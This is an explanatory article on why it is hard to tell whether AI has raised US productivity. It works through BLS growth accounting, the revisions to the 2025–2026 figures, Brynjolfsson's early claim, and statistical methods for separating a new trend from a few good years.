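# Measuring whether AI has raised productivity: the early indicators, how they mislead, and why attribution is hard

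## What productivity statistics measure

Labour productivity is an economy's output divided by the hours people work to produce it. Its growth limits how fast living standards can rise over the long run, which is why central banks, finance ministries and investors watch it. In the United States it grew by about 1.5 percent a year through the 2010s. Since the middle of 2022 it has grown by about 2.2 percent a year, according to *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026), by the University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson for the Economic Innovation Group, a policy research organisation. Output per hour rose 2.5 percent over the four quarters of 2025, according to official figures in FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026), and 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026).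 Syverson calculates that an extra 0.7 percentage points of growth a year would leave GDP per head 7 percent higher after ten years.

Generative AI, which writes text and computer code on request, spread through American business in the same years, and people disagree about whether the two are connected. When output per hour jumped in the third quarter of 2025, The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* linked the jump to heavy business investment in AI. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, saw only limited signs of a broad transformation in the output and labour market data. Syverson asks whether AI could be behind the acceleration and answers "Perhaps." The question is hard to settle partly because the official series combine many causes in one number, and identifying them takes some arithmetic.

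### Output, hours and capital

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) produces these numbers. It measures output as GDP minus general government, nonprofit institutions and private households, including the housing that owner-occupiers in effect rent to themselves. The headline figure also excludes farms, so it covers only the nonfarm business sector. Hours are those worked by employees, the self-employed and unpaid family workers, including an allowance for off-the-clock work but not paid leave. An AI tool that saves time for a tax inspector or a nonprofit hospital therefore has no direct effect on the headline figure.

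Output per hour can rise without workers getting better at their jobs. A builder moves more earth in an hour with an excavator than with a shovel. Economists call a rise in capital per hour worked capital deepening, and it raises labour productivity without any change in efficiency. To separate capital deepening from changes in efficiency, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) also publishes total factor productivity (TFP), which is output divided by a weighted index of labour and capital inputs. TFP growth is the part of output growth that growth in inputs doesn't explain. According to the BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), it includes the effects of technological change, efficiency improvements, returns to scale, the movement of resources between uses, and "other factors", though people often treat it as a measure of technology alone. Any effect of AI on TFP is mixed in with all of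 these.

The method that connects the two measures is growth accounting. It begins by splitting the growth of output:

output growth = capital share × capital growth + labour share × (hours growth + composition growth) + TFP growth

The shares are each input's share of total costs, and they add up to one. They serve as weights on the assumption that firms pay for an input roughly what it adds to output. "Composition" allows for who is doing the work. The BLS sorts hours by age, education and sex and weights each group by its share of the wage bill, so labour input grows faster than hours when the mix shifts towards better-paid groups. Subtracting hours growth from both sides gives the version that matters here:

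labour productivity growth = capital share × growth of capital per hour + labour share × growth of workforce composition + TFP growth

### The 2025 figures, worked through

In March 2026 the BLS reported that output in the private nonfarm business sector had grown 2.6 percent in 2025. Capital input grew 2.7 percent and labour input 1.1 percent. Hours contributed 0.4 percentage points of the labour growth and labour composition 0.6 (the figures do not sum exactly because of rounding). Capital and labour together grew 1.7 percent.

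Those numbers are enough to calculate the capital share. If *s* is the share, then 1.7 = 2.7*s* + 1.1(1 − *s*), so *s* = 0.6 ÷ 1.6, or 0.375, and the labour share is 0.625. Because the published figures are rounded, the true capital share could be anywhere from about 0.31 to 0.44.

Capital per hour grew by 2.7 − 0.4 = 2.3 percent, so capital deepening contributed 0.375 × 2.3, or about 0.86 percentage points. Labour composition contributed 0.625 × 0.6, or a little under 0.4 points, and TFP contributed 0.8. These add up to just over 2.0, compared with published labour productivity growth of 2.2 percent. The BLS, which works from unrounded data, puts the contributions at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to 2.1 rather than 2.2 because of rounding. Capital deepening therefore supplied about two-fifths of the growth in output per hour in 2025, slightly more than TFP did.

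The same release has the split for earlier periods, in percent a year for labour productivity and TFP and in percentage points for the contributions:

| Period | Labour productivity | Capital deepening | Composition | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 2000–07 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 2007–19 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 2019–25 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 2024 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
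| 2025 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Labour productivity growth was 0.7 percentage points higher in 2019–25 than in 2007–19. Total factor productivity (TFP) accounts for 0.4 points of the increase and capital deepening for 0.2. The recent rate looks less remarkable over a longer period. It matches the 1990s average and barely exceeds the 2.0 percent average for 1987–2025, so the weak growth of the 2010s needs explaining at least as much as the faster growth since.

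Total factor productivity (TFP) grew 1.6 percent in 2023, 1.5 percent in 2024 and 0.8 percent in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). This slowdown came as firms were taking up AI, but it is poor evidence that AI has no effect, because TFP changes from year to year with how hard firms run their existing staff and equipment. TFP and labour productivity can also grow at very different rates. In 2021 TFP grew 3.9 percent but labour productivity grew only 2.0 percent. Hours rose 5.5 percent that year as businesses reopened, while capital input rose only 2.2 percent, so capital per hour worked fell about 3 percent.

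The 2025 figures are preliminary, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) built them with six broad types of capital instead of the usual 90. A few days after their release, the official estimate of labour productivity growth in the slightly wider nonfarm business sector was 2.1 percent, FloorDaily reported. The BLS has since updated its quarterly productivity series to reflect the annual update of the national accounts published on 30 September 2026. On 20 November it published estimates of total factor productivity (TFP) by industry. TFP rose in 7 of 19 major industries in 2025, led by wholesale trade, according to Targeted News Service. At the same stage a year earlier, the BLS's *Revised total factor productivity 2024* (2025) raised TFP growth in private business from 1.3 to 1.5 percent. The 0.8 percent figure for 2025 dates from March 2026, so a revision of 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points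 would not be unusual.

### Tasks, firms and the whole economy

Arguments about AI and productivity often confuse three questions: whether AI speeds up a task, whether it makes a firm more productive, and whether it has raised the productivity of the economy. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

A hypothetical example shows how a large gain on one task can be a small gain for the economy. Suppose programmers work a fifth of the hours at a software company and spend a quarter of their time writing code, and an AI tool halves the time that writing takes. Productivity on that task doubles, but the company saves 2.5 percent of its hours (0.2 × 0.25 × 0.5). If companies like it account for a twentieth of the hours worked in the economy, the economy makes a one-time saving of about an eighth of one percent. The acceleration since 2022 is 0.7 percentage points of extra growth every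 year. To account for it, AI would have to produce similar gains in many more occupations or keep producing new gains.

Even the 2.5 percent gain depends on the company putting the saved time to use. Soto and colleagues point out that experiments usually measure something like how fast a programmer produces code, and that a 10 percent improvement there need not give the firm a proportional gain if the bottleneck is elsewhere. If code has to wait two weeks for a security review, writing it in a morning doesn't get it to customers any sooner. Similarly, a worker who finishes early and then waits for the next assignment adds no output.

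Firm-level and economy-wide productivity can move differently. A company that uses AI to write better sales pitches may win customers from a rival, raising its own sales per employee and lowering the rival's while total output stays the same. The economy's productivity can also rise without any single firm improving, if business moves from less productive firms to more productive ones. Price changes can distort the statistics too. If a consultancy halves its fees because AI has halved its costs, it may do the same work for half the revenue. Statisticians who infer the output of services from revenue will then record a fall in output unless their price index captures the fee cut.

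### Using AI and building it

AI can also enter the productivity figures through two separate channels: firms use it, and firms spend money building it.

When a law firm subscribes to an AI service, the subscription is a purchased input, like electricity. The firm's contribution to GDP is the value of its services minus the cost of its purchased inputs. If its lawyers now handle more cases in the same hours, the gain belongs in the legal industry's output, where it isn't identified as coming from AI. Soto and colleagues note that AI's contribution may be spread in this way across every industry that buys it.

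When a technology company builds a data centre, its spending counts as investment and, minus any imports, adds to GDP in the year the work takes place. The buildings and servers then add to capital input. With a capital share of 0.375, each extra percentage point of growth in capital per hour contributes nearly 0.4 points to labour productivity growth in the accounts. The contribution is the same even if no customer has yet found a good use for the machines, because growth accounting weights servers by their share of costs whether or not they are busy. Any shortfall in output appears as lower TFP, the residual.

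A rise in labour productivity that comes from building AI infrastructure is real, but it is little evidence that AI makes people better at their work. This contribution looks small up to 2024. In the BLS accounts, information processing equipment, which includes servers, contributed 0.1 percentage points to labour productivity growth that year, compared with 0.5 points a year in the 1990s. Software and other intellectual property, excluding research and development, contributed 0.4 points, twice the average for 2007–19, but the category does not show how much of that was AI. The March release did not include a comparable breakdown for 2025. That gap matters because, as Syverson observes, 2025 was the year AI infrastructure became impossible to miss in the national investment figures.

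### What attribution requires

Measuring how much AI has raised productivity means comparing the actual economy with the same economy over the same years without AI, which nobody can observe. Analysts usually use the 2010s as a stand-in. Productivity growth was 1.5 percent then and is 2.2 percent now, so they credit AI with some or all of the 0.7-point difference. But the published figures would be the same whether AI contributed nothing or more than the entire acceleration. Its contribution is zero if growth would have recovered to 2.2 percent without it, as the effects of the 2008 financial crisis faded, and 1.2 points if growth would have slipped to 1.0 percent.

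No other single series supplies the missing comparison. TFP excludes capital deepening, and therefore most of the building boom, but it still combines AI's effect with every other influence on efficiency. Surveys of AI adoption count the firms that use the technology but don't measure what those firms gained from it. Comparing industries that use AI heavily with industries that hardly use it shows the difference between the two groups but misses any effect AI had on both. Experiments have a proper control group, people doing the same work without the tool, but most measure only particular tasks. Any estimate for the whole economy has to combine several of these sources using assumptions, and much of the disagreement among economists is about those assumptions.

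The expectation that AI will eventually raise measured productivity substantially rests on history. Syverson considers AI a plausible general purpose technology, meaning one that, like electricity or the computer, spreads across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. The gains from such technologies have tended to appear late in the statistics. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The boom that economists associate with computers ran from 1995 to 2004, when productivity grew by nearly 3 percent a year. One explanation for the lag is that firms first spend years on training and reorganisation that the accounts do not record as investment. A weak early signal could therefore precede a large effect, but it is equally compatible with no effect, so the precedent helps little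 in judging the figures for 2025 or 2026.

Timing gives slightly more evidence about the cause. Syverson notes that the acceleration began when AI investment was still very small relative to the economy, and that it coincided with a burst of business formation and job-changing as the pandemic eased. Both facts suggest that AI wasn't the sole initial cause, though it may now be helping to sustain the acceleration. He adds that the longer the faster growth lasts, the more plausible it is that AI is an important driver. That seems right, since a burst of new businesses after a pandemic should fade and AI use is still spreading. But the argument depends on the faster growth being real, and the estimates are still being revised. Reuters reported that in December 2026 the BLS raised its third-quarter figure from an annual rate of 3.6 percent to 4.9 percent, barely a month after first publishing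 it.

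## How the first figures are made and revised

Revisions like the one in December are routine. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) normally publishes its first productivity estimate within 40 days of a quarter's end, before much of the information it needs exists, and then revises the estimate for years. Anyone looking for AI's effect in the latest quarter is therefore using a figure that will probably change, often by more than the 0.7 percentage points of extra growth that economists are trying to explain.

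### From source data to a first estimate

Output figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the federal agency that compiles GDP. About a month after a quarter ends, the BEA publishes an "advance" estimate of GDP, and the BLS uses the roughly 76 percent of it that nonfarm businesses produced. Many business records for the quarter aren't available yet, so the BEA fills the gaps with projections and indirect indicators, such as heating degree days, a measure of how cold the weather was. Glaser, Meyer and two other BLS economists explain this in *How large are long-term revisions to estimates of U.S. labor productivity growth?* (2024).

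Data on hours come mainly from the BLS's monthly payroll survey, which asks employers how many jobs they have and how many hours they pay for. The rest come from a survey of compensation and a survey of households. The BLS revises its payroll estimates in each of the two months after first publishing them. Most of those revisions are complete by the time it calculates productivity, so the hours data are more reliable than the output data at the first release.

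The BLS revises the productivity figure twice on a fixed schedule, about 30 days after the first release and about 60 days after that. Each release follows a new GDP estimate by about a week. Quarterly growth rates are stated as annual rates, meaning the growth that a full year at the same pace would produce. This also magnifies errors. If the BEA misses 0.25 percent of a quarter's output, the headline growth rate is wrong by one percentage point.

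The figures for the fourth quarter of 2025 illustrate this process, although a government shutdown delayed the first ones. On 5 March 2026, BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put productivity growth at 2.8 percent, with output up 2.6 percent and hours down 0.2 percent. Eight days later, the BEA halved its estimate of GDP growth for the quarter from 1.4 to 0.7 percent. BEA (2026) attributed the change to downward revisions to exports, consumer spending, government spending and investment. The revision to exports came largely from new data on what foreigners pay to use American intellectual property. The BLS cut its estimate of productivity growth to 1.8 percent on 24 March and to 1.6 percent on 7 May, as investingLive (2026) reported. By then, estimated output growth had fallen from 2.6 to 1.3 percent, while the estimate for hours had not changed.

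After the scheduled revisions, the BEA revises its estimates for several past years each September, using fuller records. For the 2026 update, the new sources included a large annual Census Bureau survey of businesses and income data from tax returns (BEA, 2026). The BEA also replaced the consumer price index it had used for computer software and accessories with a composite of several indexes, a change that can alter estimates of real output without any new information about sales. The update opened every quarter from the start of 2021 to the start of 2026 to revision, according to BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026). If the BEA keeps to five-year windows, the fourth quarter of 2025 will remain open to revision until 2030. Less often, the BEA carries out a comprehensive revision, which can change the definition of output.

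### Correcting the payroll count

The BLS also corrects the hours data once a year. The payroll survey is a sample, and the BLS has to forecast how many jobs new firms have created and closing firms have destroyed. The Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages covers 97 percent of employment but takes months to compile. Each February the BLS compares the survey's estimate for the previous March with the census and corrects 21 months of data.

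Suppose the survey overstated March employment by 600,000. The BLS lowers that month by 600,000, the month before by 550,000, the month before that by 500,000, and so on back to the previous April, which it lowers by 50,000. It has no fuller count yet for the months after March, so it starts from the corrected March level, applies the growth rates from the original sample, and adds a new forecast of jobs at opening and closing firms.

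The February 2026 correction cut the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, according to Ma's Fortune article *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (2026). The BLS lowered its estimates of hours worked for every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025 but left output unchanged, so estimated productivity rose. For the third quarter of 2025, growth in hours fell from 0.5 to 0.2 percent and productivity growth rose from 4.9 to 5.2 percent. Productivity growth for 2024 rose from 2.8 to 3.0 percent, and average annual productivity growth since the end of 2019 rose from 2.0 to 2.2 percent, partly because the same release added the fourth quarter of 2025, then estimated at 2.8 percent.

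The higher productivity figures use better evidence about hours, but they combined corrected hours with uncorrected output until the fuller output records arrived at the end of September. If employers had fewer workers than the survey suggested, they may also have produced less than the BEA had projected, and a later cut to output would then have reversed some of the gain. The hours aren't final either, because the fuller count used in February 2026 stops at March 2025. Figures for the rest of that year still depend on the sample until the next correction, in early 2027.

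### Why the errors don't cancel

Productivity is the ratio of output to hours, and errors in the two mostly don't offset each other. In *Why are initial estimates of productivity growth so unreliable?*, Jacobs and van Norden (2016) give two reasons. Firms that produce more usually employ more labour, so productivity growth varies less than output growth and an error of a given size matters more. Revisions to output and inputs are also less closely correlated than the published figures, so subtracting input growth from output growth removes much of the real movement but little of the error.

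The formula for the variance of a difference shows both effects. Productivity growth is approximately output growth minus hours growth, and the same is true of their revisions. Writing SD for standard deviation, a measure of typical spread:

variance of productivity = (SD of output)² + (SD of hours)² − 2 × correlation × SD of output × SD of hours

The growth rates can be illustrated first with made-up but reasonable numbers. If output growth has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, hours growth has a standard deviation of 2 points, and the correlation between them is 0.8, the variance of productivity growth is 9 + 4 − 9.6 = 3.4. Its standard deviation is then about 1.8 points, well below that of output growth, because the high correlation removes most of the variation.

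Glaser and colleagues compared the first estimate for each of the 64 quarters from 2000 to 2015 with the estimate five years later. The revisions to output growth had a standard deviation of 2.13 points, and those to hours growth 0.90 points. If the two were uncorrelated, revisions to productivity growth would have a variance of 4.54 + 0.81 = 5.35. Their actual standard deviation was 2.17 points, a variance of 4.71, which implies a correlation of only about 0.17. With a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation would have been about 1.5 points.

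In this example, the typical revision to productivity growth (2.17) is larger than the normal variation in productivity growth (1.8), so a first estimate can be mostly noise. The typical revision to output growth is about as large (2.13), but output growth normally varies more (3), so its first estimate is still a rough measurement.

### How large the revisions have been

The revisions that Glaser and colleagues studied averaged 1.64 percentage points in absolute size after five years, and 0.86 points by the second scheduled revision. Output was the main source, since hours growth had been revised by only 0.21 points on average by the second scheduled revision. Revisions to hours become small after about two years, and revisions to output after about five. Revisions were largest for first quarters and recession quarters.

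The five-year revision is more than twice the 0.7-point acceleration since 2022. But the revision applies to one quarter at an annual rate, while the acceleration is an average over several years, in which errors partly cancel. If revisions to different quarters were independent, their standard deviation would fall from 2.17 points for a single quarter to about 1.1 for a year and 0.6 for three years. Even three years of first estimates would then be barely enough to detect a change of 0.7 points. The published average is more reliable than this, because the BLS has already revised its older quarters several times. But assuming independence is optimistic, because the payroll correction of 2026 moved hours in the same direction for six quarters in a row, and averaging doesn't remove an error that all the quarters share. Revisions also affect estimates of the trend and versions of total factor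 productivity (TFP) that adjust for how hard firms run their staff and equipment.

First estimates have been revised down on average, but the evidence of a bias is too weak to justify marking down every new figure. Glaser and colleagues found that the average revision over five years was −0.32 points, because output growth was revised down by an average of 0.53 points and hours growth by only 0.20. A bias of that size would matter, since it is nearly half of the acceleration. But with only 64 quarters and a standard deviation of 2.17 points, the standard error of the average is about 0.27 points (2.17 divided by the square root of 64), so an average of −0.32 could easily arise by chance.

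The study found that the first estimate did not help predict early revisions, which makes them "news" in the statistical sense. An unusually high first estimate therefore does not imply a downward revision soon after. Later revisions were partly predictable. Glaser and colleagues trace most of these to the BEA's annual updates, and argue that they amount to "moving the target" rather than closing in on a fixed one, because methods, data sources and definitions change. A revised figure for 2025 may therefore differ from the original partly because the BEA has changed what it counts as output or how it adjusts for inflation.

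### The figures for 2025 and 2026

Recent quarters fit this record. The table gives nonfarm business productivity growth at an annual rate, in percent.

| Quarter | First estimate | Later estimates | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 4.9 | 5.2 | Payroll correction lowered hours |
| Q4 2025 | 2.8 | 1.8, then 1.6 | Lower output |
| Q1 2026 | 0.8 | 0.3 | Lower output |
| Q2 2026 | 1.4 | 2.1 | Higher output, after the annual update |
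| Q3 2026 | 3.6 | 4.9 | Higher output |

The changes average 0.8 points in size, close to the 0.86 that Glaser and colleagues found over a similar interval. Three went up and two went down.

The June edition of BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) lowered its estimate of output growth in the first quarter of 2026 from 1.5 to 1.0 percent. It left hours growth at 0.7 percent, so estimated productivity growth also fell by half a point. Quartz (2026) traced the revision to the BEA, which had lowered its estimate of GDP growth from 2.0 to 1.6 percent because of weaker investment and consumer spending.

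The August edition of BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put second-quarter productivity growth at 1.4 percent, and the first scheduled revision left it unchanged. The BEA's annual update at the end of September then raised the estimate of GDP growth for the quarter to 2.2 percent, from 1.5 percent in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026). In November the BLS raised its estimate of productivity growth to 2.1 percent, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

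The largest revision was to the third quarter of 2026. Reuters reported that the BEA had raised GDP growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, which led forecasters to expect productivity growth of about 4.5 percent. The BLS published 4.9 percent, a revision of 1.3 points, although GDP growth had risen by only 0.9 points. Most of the difference arises because the productivity figures exclude about a quarter of GDP, and the BEA's estimates for that part change little. If the whole revision fell on nonfarm business, 0.9 points of GDP growth would become 0.9 ÷ 0.76, or about 1.2 points of business output growth. Rounding and small changes to hours can account for the rest.

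Growth over four quarters is a better guide than the quarterly rate because it is steadier. The same revision still raised it by 0.3 points, from 2.1 to 2.4 percent, which is a large change when the debate is about 0.7 points.

### Brynjolfsson's early reading of 2025

In February 2026, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab, made the best-known case that AI's effects showed in the 2025 productivity figures. His Financial Times article, "The AI productivity take-off is finally visible", came out before the BLS had published any productivity figure for the fourth quarter, so he had to infer the year's growth from other data.

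As Ma summarised it, the argument began with the payroll correction, which showed that the economy had added only 181,000 jobs in 2025, compared with 1.46 million in 2024. Yet forecasters were estimating fourth-quarter GDP growth of 3.7 percent, and such strong growth with so few additional workers implied a surge in productivity. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity grew roughly 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the 1.4 percent average of the previous decade. He interpreted this as the start of a "harvest phase", in which firms begin to see measurable output from years of investing in AI and reorganising their work around it.

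The first premise held up. After the March release, Capital Economics' *US Productivity (Q4 2025)* (2026) noted that payroll revisions had raised productivity growth in the first three quarters of 2025 above the original estimates. But output grew much less than the other premise assumed. By mid-March, fourth-quarter GDP growth was estimated at 0.7 percent, about a fifth of the rate forecasters had been tracking. The official figure for annual productivity growth was first 2.2 percent, which Capital Economics called "hardly spectacular", and was then revised to 2.1. Using 2.1 percent instead of 2.7 reduces the excess over Brynjolfsson's 1.4 percent baseline from 1.3 points to 0.7.

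His estimate of 2.7 percent looks better against another common measure, growth from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025, which the BLS first put at 2.8 percent and then at 2.5. That measure captures only growth within the year, while the annual figure compares average productivity in 2025 with the 2024 average and so partly reflects growth during 2024. But a comparison with a decade of annual averages needs the annual figure, and on that measure productivity grew more slowly in 2025 than in 2024, when it grew 3.0 percent. Growth should not have slowed if a take-off began in 2025.

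The 2.1 percent figure dates from March 2026, before the BEA's September update reopened the whole of 2025 to revision. Growth around the turn of the year now appears somewhat stronger. In June the BLS put it at 1.6 percent for the fourth quarter of 2025 and 0.3 percent for the first quarter of 2026, an average of about 0.95. The December figures imply an average of about 1.3 percent for the same two quarters. Growth of 2.4 percent over four quarters means that the quarterly rates add up to about 9.6, and subtracting 4.9 and 2.1 for the last two leaves 2.6 for the first two. A stronger fourth quarter would add little to growth for 2025 unless the update also raised earlier quarters, because the fourth quarter has only a small weight in the annual average.

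Much of Brynjolfsson's case doesn't depend on whether growth was 2.7 or 2.1 percent. He reported finding a small group of "power users" who give entire sequences of work to AI agents and finish in hours what used to take weeks, while many firms still make minimal use of the technology. That is evidence of what AI can do inside a firm, even if national productivity had not grown at all. The claim that returns follow a long period of investment also rests on other evidence. But neither point establishes the claim in the title, that AI was already visible in the national figures. A payroll correction can show that businesses used fewer hours than the BLS had thought, but not whether AI was the reason.

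Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, concluded the opposite from that same month's look at employment, productivity and inflation data, writing that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data". He acknowledged that the effect might be late. Brynjolfsson cautioned that it would take several more periods of sustained growth to confirm a long-term trend. The next two quarterly growth rates published after his article were both first estimated at below 3 percent and then revised down. The rate for the third quarter of 2026 was first estimated at 3.6 percent and then revised up, and it is still subject to its second scheduled revision, another payroll correction and several annual updates.

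## Telling a new trend from a few good years

Even when the last of those revisions is in, economists won't know whether productivity growth has moved to a higher trend. The trend is the underlying growth rate without temporary movements, and nobody observes it directly:

growth = trend + temporary movement

The BLS can measure productivity growth, but not how much of it is trend and how much is luck. Growth of 3 percent in one year could be a 3 percent trend, or a 1.5 percent trend plus 1.5 points of good luck. Later years tell the two apart, because good luck doesn't last the way a trend does.

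### How many years it takes

The simplest way to reduce the effect of luck is to average over several years. The economists Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025), in *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth*, put the standard deviation of annual growth in US output per hour at 1.6 percentage points in first estimates and 1.5 in the most revised data. If luck in one year is unrelated to luck in the next, the standard error of an average over *n* years is 1.5 divided by the square root of *n*. Telling 2.2 percent from 1.5 percent at two standard errors requires a standard error of half the gap, or 0.35:

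1.5 ÷ √*n* = 0.35, so √*n* = 4.29 and *n* = 18.4

The test would need more than 18 years of data, or 21 if the standard deviation is 1.6. Even then, it would detect a true rise to 2.2 percent only half the time, because luck is as likely to pull the average below 2.2 as above it. The current acceleration began in the middle of 2022, so it has lasted just over four years. The standard error over four years is 0.75 points, slightly more than the acceleration. If the trend had stayed at 1.5 percent, luck alone would produce an average of 2.2 or more about 18 percent of the time.

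This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect. The trend itself changed over the decades the data cover, so the standard deviation of 1.5 overstates the temporary movement. With a standard deviation of 1.0, the answer falls to about eight years.

The calculation is too optimistic in two other ways. Goto and colleagues estimate that about 0.4 of one year's temporary movement carries over into the next, so good years tend to come together. That roughly doubles the number of years required. The 1.5 percent baseline is also an average with its own error. If it comes from the twelve years between 2007 and 2019, a standard deviation of 1.5 gives it a standard error of 1.5 ÷ √12, or 0.43. That exceeds the 0.35 the test allows, so no number of later years would be enough. With the smaller standard deviation of 1.0, the test would need about 26 later years.

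### Estimates made at the time and with hindsight

Statistical models can do somewhat better than a simple average because they give recent years more weight and allow for temporary movements that fade. In the model that Goto and colleagues use, the trend drifts a little each year, temporary movements fade, and every published figure contains some error. They fitted it to 408 editions of the output-per-hour data, published between 1968 and 2023, and 32 editions of the total factor productivity (TFP) data, published between 1995 and 2022.

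They then estimated the trend for each year in two ways. A "filtered" estimate for 2000 uses only data for the years up to 2000, as an analyst working then would have had to. A "smoothed" estimate for 2000 also uses data from later years, so the difference between the two is the effect of hindsight.

The table shows how much uncertainty about one year's trend remains as information arrives. A value of 100 represents the uncertainty, including doubt about the model's settings, before any figure for that year exists.

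| Information available | Labour productivity | TFP |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier years only, settings known | 97 | 92 |
| First estimate for the year | 81 | 87 |
| All revisions to that estimate | 67 | 78 |
| About a dozen more years of growth | 26 | 36 |

For labour productivity, data revisions remove 14 points of uncertainty and observing later growth removes 41, about three times as much. For TFP the figures are 9 and 42, a ratio of nearly five. The table measures variance, though, and the standard error is its square root, so after a dozen years the standard error for labour productivity is still about half its original size.

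Goto and colleagues also found that estimates made at the time showed real changes in the trend a few years late and sometimes showed false ones around recessions. Both errors fell well within the model's stated margins of uncertainty, so they would have misled only people who ignored those margins. The estimates usually changed little after five years. If that pattern holds, the trend for 2022 should be fairly settled by 2027 and the trend for 2025 by about 2030.

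Official estimates can change much later than that. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget and economic forecasts for Congress, estimates the trend in TFP as part of its work on how much the economy can sustainably produce. Goto and colleagues traced its estimates for four years, in percent:

| Year | Earliest estimate shown | After revisions published in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
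| 1999 | 1.3 | 2.6 to 2.7 |
| 2000 | 1.3 | 1.5 to 2.0 |
| 2008 | 1.2 | −0.6 to −0.4 |
| 2010 | 1.2 | about 3.0 |

A decade or two later, the estimates for 1999, 2008 and 2010 had moved by 1.3 to 1.8 points. The estimate for 2000 ended within 0.7 points of where it began, although it had changed substantially in between.

New data explain little of this, since official estimates of actual TFP growth in 2010 stayed near 3 percent throughout. CBO at first treated most of that growth as temporary and later cut its trend estimate to 0.6 percent. In March 2021 it raised the estimate to 3.0 percent, in effect counting all of the growth as trend. But a rate that rises from about −0.5 percent in 2008 to 3 percent in 2010 is hardly a trend in the ordinary sense. The 2021 revision seems to reflect a change in how CBO separates trend from cycle more than new information about 2010. Goto and colleagues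 acknowledge that their own model, whose estimates settle within about five years, offers little insight into such late revisions. The estimated trend for a given year thus depends on the method as well as on hindsight.

### The probability of a high-growth period

Another family of models, known as regime-switching models, assumes that the trend jumps between a high rate and a low one and stays at each for years. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), by the bank's economists Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster, uses one. Their model uses only past productivity growth in the US business sector, with no information about AI, investment or anything else that might explain it. It estimates which periods had high average growth and which had low, and how likely it is that the economy is in a high-growth period now.

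A simplified example with invented numbers shows what the probability means. Suppose growth averages 1.5 percent a year in low periods and 3 percent in high ones, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points around each average. Before looking at recent data, an economist puts the chance of being in a high period at 20 percent. Three years averaging 3 percent are about 4.5 times as likely in a high period as in a low one, so the probability rises to 53 percent. Three years averaging 2.5 percent raise it only to 29 percent. Even three years averaging the high-period rate therefore leave the odds close to even, and the result depends heavily on the initial 20 percent estimate.

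Abdelrahman and Foerster ran their model once on labour productivity and once on utilization-adjusted TFP, which removes the estimated effect of changes in how hard firms work their existing staff and equipment. For the fourth quarter of 2025, the model estimated the probability of a high-growth period at about 57 percent using labour productivity and about 21 percent using TFP. They concluded that neither result was strong enough to show that such a period had begun.

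The two results differ partly because capital deepening, such as a surge of spending on data centres, can raise the 57 percent probability but not the 21 percent one. The 57 percent is therefore the better guide to whether output per hour is growing faster for any reason, and the 21 percent to whether the economy is finding better ways to produce. Neither figure estimates the probability that AI caused the faster growth.

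Both numbers also depend on the assumption that only two growth rates are possible. A trend that had risen from 1.5 to 2.2 percent and stayed there might fit neither period well. *Lessons from the Latest Data on U.S. Productivity* (Jacobs and van Norden, 2010) makes this objection to an earlier two-rate model by James Kahn and Robert Rich, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York used. It notes that the model's probabilities could change substantially for several years after the first estimate. It also cites Luca Benati's findings that the data favour a continuously changing trend and that important changes in it become apparent only after several years.

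### How the 1990s boom looked at the time

The usual reply to such weak results is that the computer boom of the 1990s looked just as uncertain at first. Abdelrahman and Foerster tested this by rerunning their model on data ending in 1997. With the full history, both measures place the economy in a high-growth period in the mid-1990s. With the shortened history, the probabilities of high growth were rising in 1996 and 1997 but fell short of certainty, and labour productivity gave a more optimistic result than TFP, as it does now. The rerun used today's revised figures, so the picture was even less clear to people working with the original ones.

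The San Francisco Fed analysis finds grounds for "cautious optimism" in the resemblance. The rerun does show that the probability can be middling even after a boom has begun. But the analysis uses an episode already known to have turned out well. Judging how encouraging the resemblance is would also require knowing how often the probability rose to similar levels and no boom followed, and the analysis does not count those cases. An investment boom also tends to lift labour productivity ahead of TFP whether or not the investments pay off, so that part of the resemblance adds little reason for optimism.

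Officials in the 1990s had even less evidence. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, recalls in her speech *The AI Moment?* (2026) that businesses were spending heavily on computers and software while official productivity growth hardly responded. Citing work by Richard Anderson and Kevin Kliesen, she points out that the data arriving in 1995 and 1996 showed no acceleration, but later revisions showed that one had begun before 1995. Ordinary errors in the early data were enough to hide the start of the boom, since Anderson and Kliesen also found, according to Jacobs and van Norden, that the revisions were not unusually large or slow by historical standards.

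In December 1995 Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, told colleagues that computers ought to be raising measured productivity and that the main reason they weren't was that "the data are lousy". He relied instead on the surge in investment and on what executives told him about their businesses. Daly's examples are retailers using software to hold less stock and trucking firms using satellite navigation to make fewer empty trips. The Federal Reserve held off on the interest rate increases that standard models implied, and the economy kept growing quickly without the inflation those models predicted.

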